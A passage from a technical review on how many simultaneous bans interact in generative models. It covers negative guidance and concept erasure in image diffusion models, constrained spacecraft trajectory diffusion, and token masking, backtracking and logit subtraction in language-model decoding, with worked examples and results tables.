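Some category always ranks first, even for a harmless prompt, so choosing a category doesn't determine when the sampler should do nothing. This probably explains why FID on harmless captions barely changed for Safe Latent Diffusion. The method also needs an extra prediction for each category. With seven categories, the time per image rose from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds, or about a second per category, so a list of 50 separate bans might take nearly a minute. The SAFREE version added almost no time.

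*InGuard* (2026) selects only the relevant groups from 34 forbidden concepts. If its classifier detects any pornographic risk, it removes all 13 pornographic concepts from the representation of the prompt, and it treats its 11 gore concepts the same way. For copyrighted characters, it removes only the character concerned, since removing unrelated ones would disturb the image for no benefit. When a prompt carries several risks, it merges the relevant groups. This handles mixed prompts more directly than making a single choice, but it depends on the classifier's labels.

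Activating bans only when they are needed can greatly reduce the damage to harmless images. *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models* compared a fixed negative prompt with an adaptive one as guidance strength rose from 7.5 to 20. With the fixed prompt, the success rate of P4D attacks fell from 29.8% to zero, but FID on ordinary captions rose from 107 to 153. With the adaptive prompt, the success rate fell from 49.7% to 11.3%, and FID rose only from 8 to 15, probably because the method found little to ban in most of the ordinary images. FID is unreliable with only 100 captions, but the gap is very large. The experiment varied the strength and timing of the bans rather than their number, so it doesn't show how quality changes as more bans are added.

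### Removing a direction instead of subtracting it

One way to keep bans separate is to limit how far the user's prompt can push the image towards each forbidden concept. Kang and Lin (2026), in *NEGATE*, do this for text-to-video models. Let δ be the guidance from the whole prompt, and a the direction towards a negated concept, such as "vehicles" in "a highway at sunset, with no vehicles". The method requires a·δ to stay below a bound b, which tightens to zero during sampling. If δ breaks the bound, the smallest possible correction is

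δ − [(a·δ − b) / ‖a‖²] a.

If δ already satisfies the bound, nothing changes, so an irrelevant ban has no effect. At b = 0, the method stops the prompt from promoting vehicles but doesn't push the image away from them, so a model that usually puts cars on highways may still do so.

Two such corrections can interfere with each other. Suppose the guidance is (1, 2), and the directions towards two forbidden concepts are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). The guidance has a component of 1 towards each. Removing the first component leaves (0, 2). Then removing the second leaves (0.96, 0.72), which points towards the first concept almost as strongly as the original guidance did. The closest guidance that satisfies both bounds is (0, 0), which removes everything the user asked for in these two dimensions. In this case, the conflict comes from the directions of the two forbidden concepts, and keeping the bans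 separate doesn't avoid it.

Kang and Lin tested prompts with several bans, such as a classroom with no students, teacher or books. GPT-4o found a violation in 52% of their model's videos, compared with 78% to 96% for three other video models. For prompts with one absent object, the rate was 64% for their model and 68% to 82% for the others. The two groups of prompts used different scenes, with 50 prompts in each, so the lower rate with several bans doesn't mean that more bans helped. Their model's videos also matched the full prompts slightly better than the other models' videos did, but the study did not measure diversity.

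It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the projection, the component meant to enforce the bans. Across all eight types of negation in the test, the violation rate was 23.0% for the full method and 36.3% for Mochi, the best of the other models. With the projection switched off, the rate was 26.3%, so about three-quarters of the advantage over Mochi remained.

### Constraints on spacecraft trajectories

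Negation has produced low violation rates in models that plan spacecraft landings, where a formula defines exactly what is forbidden. In *Compositional Diffusion Models for Powered Descent Trajectory Generation with Flexible Constraints*, Briden, Zucchelli and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model to generate a whole landing trajectory at once. They then added a rule that the model had not seen in training: above a certain speed, the craft must not tilt more than 10 degrees from its direction of travel.

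The experiment used 50 trajectories of 20 time steps each. Without the rule, 15.8% of the time steps violated it. Adding an energy penalty proportional to the square of the violation reduced this to 12.7%. A version that used negation reduced it to 0.6%.

The negation version does not sample from the exact target, though. Its energy is

1.3 E_traj − 0.3 λ × margin²,

where E_traj is the trajectory model's energy, λ is a scaling constant, and the margin is how comfortably the trajectory obeys the rule (zero if it breaks it). This keeps rewarding trajectories for moving further from the limit, even when they already obey the rule. The factor of 1.3 also exaggerates the model's existing preferences, so if one permitted trajectory was 100 times as likely as another, it becomes about 400 times as likely before the reward for the margin. This distortion matters less here than in an image generator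 because the trajectories are only starting points for a conventional optimiser, which enforces the constraints afterwards.

Briden, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Policies for Generative Modeling of Spacecraft Trajectories*, added a rule that requires the craft to stay above a minimum angle as it approaches the landing site. Violations fell from almost 10% of trajectory segments to 4.5%. They call this negation too, but their constraint energy is minus a penalty, so subtracting it adds the penalty. The formula therefore never divides by a density that could approach zero. The penalty is almost zero when a trajectory obeys the rule by a wide margin, so an irrelevant ban would have little effect.

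The same paper comes closest to combining several bans when it steers landings away from a set of obstacles. Briden and colleagues first merge the obstacles into one map of landing risk, which provides a single energy. The share of landings at sites with more than 10% risk fell from 11% to under 7%. Merging the obstacles is much like banning "any of these", as Takagi and Sugiyama did with four kinds of vehicle. But merging can still weaken a ban, because the algorithm adds the risks of nearby obstacles and then divides the map by its highest value. Two obstacles close together can therefore reduce the recorded risk of an isolated one by almost half.

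These results support negation with explicit constraints, but they aren't evidence that many separate bans combine well, because each experiment used one rule or one merged map. The 2024 paper derives an upper limit on the error from adding several models' scores, and this limit grows with the number of models. However, the limit applies to products and becomes very loose near the end of sampling, so it doesn't show how quickly the actual error grows.

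The main advantage of the spacecraft models is that software can calculate exactly whether a trajectory breaks a rule, and by how much, whereas an image generator has to estimate whether a picture is violent from learned patterns. The exact check also lets rejection sampling discard every trajectory that breaks a rule, however many rules there are.

Image generators can use the same backstop with an imperfect detector. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) found negative guidance alone unreliable for generating images without a particular concept, such as faces without glasses. The most stable method combined it with a filter that discarded a random start if a vision-language model detected the concept in the resulting image. With several bans, such a filter could catch forbidden concepts that appear because the bans interfere with each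 other, but it could not restore permitted images that the guidance had already made too rare.

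## Does removing many concepts from the model's weights avoid the interference?

Erasing many concepts from a model's weights doesn't avoid the interference, because the edits share one set of weights and interfere there. The sampler no longer has to reconcile several forbidden directions while it makes an image. Erasure also suits models that anyone can download, since users can switch off a safeguard that runs alongside the model, as Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*. The edits mostly keep the banned concepts out, and the interference usually shows up as over-exclusion.

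### How an edit redirects a concept

A text encoder turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding, c. In its cross-attention layers, the image network multiplies each embedding by two matrices to get a key and a value. *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the key guides where a concept appears in the picture and the value supplies what it looks like. To erase "Tom Cruise", an engineer can change the value matrix W so that his name produces the value that "person" used to produce. Researchers call the substitute concept, here "person", an anchor.

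Closed-form methods, such as Unified Concept Editing (UCE), calculate the change Δ directly by minimising

‖(W + Δ)C₁ − WC\*‖² + ‖ΔC₀‖².

The columns of C₁ are the embeddings of the concepts to erase, those of C\* are the embeddings of their anchors, and those of C₀ are the embeddings of the concepts to keep. The first term redirects the erased concepts towards their anchors, and the second penalises any change to the concepts to keep. This is a least-squares problem that a computer can solve in seconds.

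Other methods use training. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) describes two early ones. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes the network with negative guidance, and Concept Ablation maps the target towards a generic anchor. MACE, a method for erasing many concepts, trains a small adapter for each concept, which is a pair of narrow matrices, A and B, whose product modifies W. MACE then merges the adapters by fitting a single matrix that should reproduce each adapter's output on its own concept and the original output on general text. The result is the same kind of compromise as in closed-form editing.

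### Why edits disturb one another

Suppose every embedding has length 1. The smallest change to W that gives concept c₁ the anchor's value is

Δ = W(c\* − c₁)c₁ᵀ.

This edit moves the value of any other embedding c by W(c\* − c₁) multiplied by the similarity c₁·c. If "cup" and "wine glass" had a similarity of 0.6, erasing "cup" would shift the value of "wine glass" in the same direction as the value of "cup", by 60% as much.

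Lee, Mai and colleagues observed this pattern when they erased the style "Abstractionism" (*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2025). The closer another style's embedding was to Abstractionism's, the more its keys and values changed, and the less often the model could still produce that style.

An edit can leave a particular neighbour unchanged if it uses a vector perpendicular to that neighbour's embedding in place of c₁. For c₁ to still reach its anchor, this vector has to be 1.25 times as long at a similarity of 0.6 and 3.2 times as long at 0.95. A longer vector disturbs unprotected words more. If the erased embedding is a combination of retained ones, no linear edit can erase it and preserve all of them.

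The effects of several edits add up, especially if the concepts share an anchor. For example, 100 erased concepts might have original values of length 1 that are perpendicular to one another and to their anchors' values, which also have length 1. If the concepts share an anchor, every shift W(c\* − cᵢ) contains the same term, Wc\*, so any two shifts have a cosine of 0.5 even though the concepts are unrelated. If a prompt's embedding has a similarity of 0.05 to each erased concept, a single edit moves the prompt's value by 5% of the intended shift for an erased concept. A hundred edits move it by half an intended shift if every concept has its own perpendicular anchor, but by about 3.6 intended shifts if they all share one.

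Lee and colleagues found that different targets with the same anchor produce highly correlated weight changes. They suggest that sharing an anchor may confine the changes to fewer weights, while separate anchors may spread them more widely. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) argue against a fixed generic anchor because using one doesn't account for the effect on other concepts. They choose an anchor for each target instead and report that this preserves unrelated concepts better.

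### Erasing many concepts together

Tu and colleagues tested how damage to retained concepts grows as more concepts are erased. They selected objects and celebrities that Stable Diffusion draws recognisably, and retained 100 of each in every test. After erasure, they generated eight images of each retained concept and measured "domain-specific accuracy", the share of images in which a classifier recognises the right object or person. The unedited model scored about 97% for objects and 87% for celebrities, though these figures are slightly inflated because the team chose the objects for their high scores.

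| Erased concepts | Retained objects: MACE | Retained objects: Tu and colleagues | Retained celebrities: MACE | Retained celebrities: Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 objects | 92.87% | 93.38% | 83.87% | 84.63% |
| 10 objects, 10 celebrities | 81.25% | 87.00% | 81.62% | 81.63% |
| 20 objects | 79.87% | 82.50% | 81.00% | 83.25% |
| 20 objects, 20 celebrities | 59.12% | 73.88% | 76.62% | 82.00% |
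| 30 objects, 30 celebrities, 4 sexual terms | 50.63% | 65.00% | 78.50% | 83.38% |

With MACE, erasing 20 objects instead of 10 lowered accuracy on retained objects from 92.87% to 79.87%. Adding 10 celebrities to the first 10 objects lowered it almost as much, although celebrities and objects have little in common. The classifier recognised erased objects in only 5% to 9% of images, however many concepts were erased, so checking only for banned content would hardly have revealed a problem.

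The experiment used one list of each length, so some of the decline may depend on which objects were chosen. For example, nine of the 30 erased objects in the last row are birds, and the retained objects include hummingbirds and toucans.

Tu and colleagues' own method groups related concepts under a parent, such as "bird" or "person", and trains one adapter per group. It fixes the matrix B so that B times the parent's embedding is zero, which prevents the adapter from changing what the parent word produces, whatever values training gives to A. The method clearly helped with the longer lists, but it still lost about a third of the retained objects in the last row.

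The special choice of B accounts for only part of the improvement. In a separate comparison, retained-object accuracy was 56.5% with ordinary adapters, 59.9% with a random fixed B and 61.5% with the specially constructed B. The main results give 65.0% for what appears to be the same method. Grouping mainly saved storage. Average accuracy was 72.9% with grouping and 72.5% with a separate adapter for each concept, but the separate adapters took up four times as much space.

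### Erasing concepts one after another

Requests to remove a person or an artist's style usually arrive over time. Developers can handle each new request by starting again from the original model, which takes a lot of computation, or by editing the already edited model. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on sequences of 12 styles and 12 objects. Both stopped the model from drawing the erased concepts, but only the sequential edits made it quickly lose its ability to draw other things.

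They attribute the loss to drift in the weights. The distance from the original weights grew with each request under sequential editing but stayed nearly constant when they erased all the concepts together. Sequential editing caused much more drift even with the same number of training steps, so extra training alone doesn't explain the difference.

Erasing each concept independently and then merging the models reduced the damage. But Lee and colleagues also found that many concepts disappear abruptly once an edit passes a certain strength, so a merge that weakens the edits can bring a banned concept back.

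In *HyperErase*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of a ruined model with a perfect leakage score. They used ESD to erase 14 concepts, including nudity, and counted exposed body parts in images from 4,703 risky prompts. The count fell from 621 for the original model to 357 after erasing nudity alone, 204 after erasing all 14 concepts jointly, and 0 or 1 after erasing them sequentially, depending on whether nudity came first or last. But sequential erasure also raised FID on ordinary captions from about 18 to between 171 and 199, so the model no longer produced usable images of anything.

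Their alternative, HyperErase, trains a second network to generate a separate adapter for each prompt, which avoids merging. Trained on all 14 concepts together, it left 359 exposed body parts, about as many as ESD left when erasing nudity alone, with an FID of 17.0. When the second network learned the concepts one at a time, starting with nudity, the count was 666 because later training had overwritten the erasure.

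Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested much longer sequences in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*. They erased 100 celebrities one by one, with "person" as the shared anchor, and measured image quality and prompt-following after 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 edits. FID measures how far each model's images are from the unedited model's, and the CLIP score measures how well images match their captions (higher is better). On unrelated captions, FID rose as edits accumulated for SPEED, a closed-form method that protects a fixed list of retained concepts, but stayed roughly stable for their own method, CEASE. The table gives the results after all 100 edits.

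| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised | FID, unrelated captions | CLIP score, unrelated captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 88.0% | 70.6% | 0 | 26.52 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 241.4 | 13.15 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.7 | 24.26 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 107.2 | 22.14 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 46.2 | 26.24 |

No single column is enough to judge a method. Concept Ablation's images of unrelated scenes were only slightly worse than those of CEASE, but the model could no longer generate any of the celebrities it was supposed to keep, along with the erased ones.

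Wu and colleagues explain the accumulated damage with the linear algebra above. Each edit to a single-token concept has the form αβᵀ, where β determines how strongly a prompt activates the edit and α is the direction in which the value moves. The squared size of the total change to a prompt c is

Σᵢⱼ (βᵢ·c)(αᵢ·αⱼ)(βⱼ·c).

They subtract the squared size of the one intended edit, if there is one, and call the rest accumulated noise. Splitting c into a part along the anchor "person" and a remainder shows two sources of this noise. The first is repeated activation of the anchor. Every edit slightly changes what "person" produces, and these changes accumulate in any prompt related to it. The second is overlap between the directions α, so the effects of different edits can reinforce each other.

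CEASE adds a constraint for each source. Every edit must leave the value of the anchor, "person", unchanged. When earlier edits substantially affect a new target, the method also removes the part of the new edit that points in the main directions of the earlier ones. SPEED's FID was 107.2. Protecting the anchor alone reduced it to 48.6, and avoiding past directions alone reduced it to 59.7. Using both gave 46.2, so protecting the anchor alone provides nearly all of the benefit. The order of the celebrities made little difference to these averages. Over five random orders, FID was 46.3 with a standard deviation of 0.7.

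The decomposition doesn't explain all the damage, though. Measured noise on unrelated captions was slightly lower for UCE than for CEASE, but UCE's images were much worse. The measurement covers only the value matrices, and UCE also changes the keys. CEASE also erased much less on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the judge still recognised erased celebrities in 34.2% of images, compared with 12.2% for SPEED.

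Some other methods may also keep working after repeated edits. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) reports that erased styles never reappeared during a sequence of requests, and that the model could still generate other styles and objects. It supports this with sample images.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Erasing even one concept can also damage concepts that nobody prohibited. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested erasure on 79 everyday objects, using prompts that varied their size, colour and material. After each of four methods had erased "cup", image-recognition models found a cup in about 10% of images or fewer when the prompt asked for one. But accuracy for "wine glass" also fell, from over 90% to between 41% and 48%. Across the benchmark,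 average accuracy on concepts that should have survived fell from about 92% to between 53% and 68%, with the largest drops for the concepts most similar to the erased one.

The same edits were too narrow in other ways. After they erased a broad category such as "vehicle", users could still get its members by asking for a car or a bicycle. In eight of eleven categories, at least 78% of such requests still produced the banned category. Erasure also moved attributes between objects. When a model that could no longer draw couches was asked for a blue couch and a potted plant, it sometimes made the plant blue. The second object took on the first one's attribute about 35% of the time before erasure and between 52% and 62% of the time after.

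Saha and colleagues tried to close these gaps by erasing all 63 variants of an object, such as "red couch" and "large couch". Erasing them one at a time removed the object more effectively than erasing them together. But they charted only how often the target still appeared, so some of this success may reflect the general damage that Lee and colleagues found after sequential edits.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduced EraseBench, a benchmark that tests how erasing one concept affects several kinds of related concept. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the related concepts, such as a tiger after erasing "cat", a similar painter after erasing Van Gogh, or the moon after erasing "sun".

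| Method | Similar-looking objects | Similar artists | Paired concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

UCE preserved neighbouring concepts best but was the least effective at erasing the targets. In the tests with similar-looking objects, the classifier still recognised the erased object in 41.8% of UCE's images, compared with 8.1% for Receler. Images of the neighbours also contained more distortions, and human judges preferred the original model's versions.

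Adding neighbours to the list of retained concepts helped preserve them, but the erased concept gradually returned as the list grew. The linear algebra would lead us to expect this if the retained embeddings together nearly reproduce the erased one. Choosing a more specific anchor, such as "Post-Impressionism" for Van Gogh, did not reliably help either.

Amara and colleagues also ran a small test of erasing several concepts at once. Images of similar-looking objects scored 71.9 for quality (higher means fewer distortions) after a single erasure and 71.4 when the list also included unrelated concepts. Adding paraphrases of the same concept raised the score to 78.3. Grouping synonyms may do less harm than banning unrelated concepts, though the test doesn't show how either effect grows with longer lists.

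### Substitution is not conditioning

Most of these methods would miss the target distribution even if their edits never interfered, because they redirect the forbidden outputs' probability to a substitute. Conditioning, which defines the target, spreads that probability over all the permitted outputs in proportion to their original probabilities.

In the earlier toy model, violence and gambling together make up 20% of outputs. If an edit replaced both with the meadow, the meadow would appear 60% of the time, and the harbour and the boxing match 20% each. The exact target is 50%, 25% and 25%. The edited model would produce no banned outputs, but the meadow would be three times as common as the harbour instead of twice. If all bans share one substitute, this excess grows as further bans remove more probability.

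ESD instead trains the network to imitate fixed-weight negative guidance, so it inherits that method's errors. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes between methods that steer the model away from a concept and methods that destroy its ability to produce the concept. Neither mechanism ensures that permitted images keep their relative frequencies.

Substitution can still be the better choice for prompts that name a banned concept. When Wu and colleagues prompted the unedited model for images of the celebrities they planned to erase, the judge recognised the celebrity in 88% of them. Exact conditioning would keep only the other 12%, which are mostly poor likenesses or images the judge failed to identify. A generic portrait is probably more useful to the person who typed the prompt.

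The argument is weaker for prompts that don't name the concept. For example, editing the embedding of Van Gogh's name may barely change the results of the earlier café-terrace prompt, which often produces his style without naming him. Exact conditioning would still remove the imitations. An operator could try to build this into the weights by filtering the base model's outputs and fine-tuning on what remains, but would need to filter again whenever the list of bans changes.

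## What do banned words and subtracted logits do to a language model's other outputs?

Software can read and change the probability a language model gives to every possible token, so it can remove a forbidden word before the sampler picks the next token. For vaguer bans, such as a ban on toxic text, it can subtract the logits of a second model that has learned to write such text. Both methods adjust one token at a time, but the correct adjustment depends on how the rest of the text is likely to turn out, so permitted texts don't keep their relative frequencies.

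### Blocking tokens one step at a time

Local masking sets the probability of every next token that would break a rule to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one, and samples the next token from them. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that commercial systems widely use this method, mostly to enforce formats such as JSON. Masking works the same way for bans.

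Suppose a model writes three binary digits at random, and we ban the sequence "11". Five of the eight strings remain, so each should have probability 1/5. Under local masking, the first digit is still 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it is 1, the next digit has to be 0 and the last is free, so 100 and 101 each get 1/4. If the string starts with 01, the last digit has to be 0, so 010 also gets 1/4. That leaves 1/8 each for 000 and 001. The table also shows what happens when we add a second ban.

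| String | "11" banned: target | Masking | "11" and "000" banned: target | Masking | "11" and "101" banned: target | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1/5 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 001 | 1/5 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 010 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

With only "11" banned, the error starts at the first digit. Three of the four strings that start with 0 obey the ban, but only two of the four that start with 1 do, so the first digit should be 0 with probability 3/5, not 1/2. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the general correction, which multiplies each permitted token's probability by the chance that the unmodified model, continuing from that token, would finish without breaking a rule. Computing this chance exactly requires adding up the probabilities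 of all possible continuations, so practical methods estimate it.

Adding a ban can remove the error or make it worse. Banning "000" as well leaves two permitted strings after each first digit, so masking becomes exact. Banning "101" instead leaves three permitted strings after 0 and only "100" after 1. The first digit should now be 1 a quarter of the time, but masking still chooses it half the time, so it produces "100" twice as often as it should. In general, masking is exact if, at every step, all the permitted tokens have the same chance of leading to a text that obeys the rules, which the number of bans doesn't determine.

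The error can be much larger when the bans fall unevenly across prefixes. In an example from Özgü and colleagues, the model writes five random binary digits, and a rule excludes every string that starts with 0 except 00000. Seventeen strings remain, so 00000 should appear 1/17 of the time, but masking produces it half the time.

### Which texts masking favours

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* gives a formula for the distortion. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that masking changes the probability of a valid text from p(x) to

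p(x) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ),

where αₜ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t. For 010 with "11" banned, only the last step has a forbidden option, so the result is (1/8) / (1/2) = 1/4. Each step on its own is the smallest possible change to the next-token distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But these small changes don't add up to the smallest change to the distribution of whole texts, because the exact target divides every permitted text by the same number, the surviving mass.

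Masking favours texts that came close to breaking a rule. Suppose 10% of a model's sentences start with "He called her a", and the model follows these words with a slur 90% of the time and with "genius" the rest of the time. It then writes "He called her a genius" 1% of the time. Conditioning on "no slurs" would raise this to 1.1%, but masking raises it to 10%, because the model starts the sentence as often as before and can only finish it with "genius". An operator who bans slurs probably doesn't want the model to keep writing sentences that lead up to them.

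Small differences at each step can also add up over a long text. Suppose banned words have a total probability of 0.1% at every step of one 1,000-token text and 0.2% at every step of another. Masking then makes the second text 2.7 times as likely, relative to the first, as it should be. If the banned probability were the same throughout both texts, masking would not change their relative probability, however long the ban list was.

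Masking passes two of the checks on combined bans. Reordering the list or repeating an entry doesn't change the result, because at each step the software blocks every token that any ban forbids.

### Banning words that share a first token

Many words take up several tokens, which makes it harder to ban one word without affecting others. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model might write as "cat" followed by "atonic". Simple token banning lowers the logit of the first token by 100 everywhere, so the model can no longer write "cat" or any other word that starts with that token. Banning the phrase "voice barely above a whisper" in this way also bans the word "voice".

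Fixed changes to logits can have similar side effects even without a hand-written ban list. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) describes a set of logit changes, learned in training to improve accuracy, that suppressed 5,602 tokens. One was the fragment "ime", which was suppressed because words such as "time" and "prime" had tended to appear in worse answers.

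Local masking is more precise because it can block "atonic" only where it follows "cat", but by then the text already contains "cat" and has to continue from there. Once a whole banned pattern has appeared, Paech and colleagues' Antislop sampler goes back to the pattern's first token, lowers that token's probability there, and samples again.

To compare the methods, suppose that at some point in a story the base model would write "catatonic" 20% of the time, the ordinary word "cat" 20% of the time and "dog" 60% of the time. With "catatonic" banned, the results are:

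| Method | "cat" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact target | 25% | 75% |
| Token banning | 0% | 100% |
| Local masking | 40% | 60% |
| Backtracking, full strength | 20% | 80% |

Masking moves all of the probability of "catatonic" to "cat", and backtracking moves it all to "dog". The exact target divides it between them in proportion to their original probabilities. *AdapTrack* (2025), which aims to avoid distortion in constrained decoding, also requires valid texts to keep their relative odds. Backtracking violates this requirement because it penalises the first token that "cat" and "catatonic" share, even though that token is permitted on its own.

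Backtracking also leaves everything before the banned pattern in place, so it would not make "He called her a" any rarer. Rejection sampling avoids this by discarding the entire text. In the binary example with "11" banned, full-strength backtracking gives 28% each to 000 and 001, 19% to 010, and 12.5% each to 100 and 101. Each of the five should get 20%. Backtracking makes 000 and 001 too common because it replaces the first 1 with a 0 whenever "11" appears, whereas masking made them too rare.

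Paech and colleagues designed the sampler to stop models from overusing certain words and phrases while still allowing them when nothing else fits, not to match the exact target. The sampler multiplies the probability of the word or phrase's first token by 10^(−10s), where the strength s is between 0 and 1, and then discards any candidate whose probability is too small compared with the most likely one. If it picks the same token again, it allows the word or phrase.

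In one example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the list of banned words. The word has a probability of 0.99, and the next best candidate, "mural", has 0.0005. At s = 0.2, the penalty reduces "tapestry" to 0.0099, but "mural" is still only about 5% as likely, below the example's 10% cut-off, so the sampler still chooses "tapestry". At s = 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the listed patterns from ordinary stories but allowed them when a prompt explicitly asked for them.

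### Thousands of banned phrases

Paech and colleagues tested lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 overused words and phrases on Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 12B. They generated 1,000 stories per condition, and GPT-5 graded the writing from 0 to 100. The unmodified model scored 67.8. Token banning lowered the score to 28 at 8,000 patterns, and the stories contained repetition, misspellings and incoherence. The Antislop sampler removed every listed pattern, and its stories scored slightly higher than the unmodified model's.

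The sampler is slow, however, because it regenerates part of the text each time it backtracks. Throughput fell by 69% with a list of 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures because most users would not need lists that long.

They also tried training the bans into the model's weights. Each training example consists of a story up to the point where a banned pattern began, the token that began it, and the alternative tokens that met the sampler's criteria there. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method, trains the model to prefer one acceptable token to the rejected one. Their own method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), uses several acceptable tokens at once. It stops increasing the preference for them once they are far enough ahead of the rejected one, and it penalises changes to the logits of all other tokens.

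| Method | Patterns on the list | Reduction in banned patterns | Writing quality | Vocabulary diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91.0 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 81.9 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 73.9 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101.1 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 97.7 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95.1 |

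With longer lists, DPO still suppressed about the same share of banned patterns, but the stories got worse and their vocabulary shrank by a quarter. FTPO preserved quality and most of the vocabulary, but the share of banned patterns that remained rose from 7.6% to 16.6%. Part of that rise may be due to which patterns were banned, since the longer lists contain phrases the shorter ones don't.

FTPO's safeguards were essential. When Paech and colleagues in effect disabled the rule that stops the push, suppression rose to 98.2%, but writing quality fell to 19.6 and the output degenerated into single words repeated endlessly.

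These results show that a model can avoid thousands of phrases and still write well, but neither the grades nor the diversity score measures whether permitted stories kept their relative frequencies. The improvement in quality suggests that the distribution has changed in ways the team welcomed.

### Subtracting a model of unwanted text

No word list can capture a ban on toxicity, because harmless words can make a toxic sentence. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained one model on toxic comments (the "anti-expert") and another on non-toxic comments (the "expert"), and used the difference between them to steer a third, the base model. If P, P⁺ and P⁻ are the next-token probabilities of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the combined model draws from

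P × (P⁺ / P⁻)^α,

rescaled to sum to one. In terms of logits, this adds α times the difference between the expert and the anti-expert. The team also tested a version with no expert, in which the base model takes its place, so that the formula becomes P × (P / P⁻)^α. This is fixed-weight negative guidance, applied to tokens instead of images.

The experiment used GPT-2 Large as the base model, with α = 2, and generated 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and a high value often indicates clumsy writing. The last column shows how varied the three-token sequences are.

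| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Expert and anti-expert | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| Anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |

Liu, Sap and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the subtraction-only version to a less useful contrast between the two models. The formula may also contribute, because it changes probabilities too much in response to tiny risks, as it does in image models. Suppose the text has a 0.1% chance of turning out toxic after one token and a 0.2% chance after another. Subtraction at α = 2 multiplies the ratio of the first token's probability to the second's by four, while conditioning on "not toxic" would hardly change it.

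Exact conditioning would subtract probabilities rather than logits. If π is the chance that the current text will end up toxic, the correct next-token distribution is

(P − πP⁻) / (1 − π),

provided that P⁻ describes the base model's own toxic texts. This can never raise a token's probability by more than a factor of 1/(1 − π). Logit subtraction has no such limit, which becomes important when several models are subtracted.

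*Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the subtraction-only formula to models that design proteins, using an anti-expert trained on toxic proteins.

### What several subtracted models do to unlikely tokens

DExperts' formula extends easily to several bans by subtracting the logits of several anti-experts, but Liu, Sap and colleagues did not try this. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, provide a general theory of such combinations. For each next token, they look for the distribution P that minimises

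λ₁ KL(P‖Q₁) + … + λₙ KL(P‖Qₙ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Q₁ to Qₙ are the models' distributions, and a negative weight λ pushes P away from a model. The solution multiplies the models' probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

The weights must have a positive sum, or the problem has no meaningful solution. If the base model has a weight of 1, the subtracted weights must total less than 1. Below that limit, each new ban also changes the strength of the earlier ones. The table shows the resulting powers when every subtracted model has a weight of 0.3.

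| Subtracted models | Power of the base model | Power of each subtracted model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | −0.43 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 10 | −3 |
| 4 | No solution | No solution |

Going from one ban to three makes the first ban seven times as strong, even though its stated weight stays the same. It also greatly exaggerates the base model's preferences wherever the subtracted models don't share them. An operator can avoid this by setting the exponents directly, as DExperts does.

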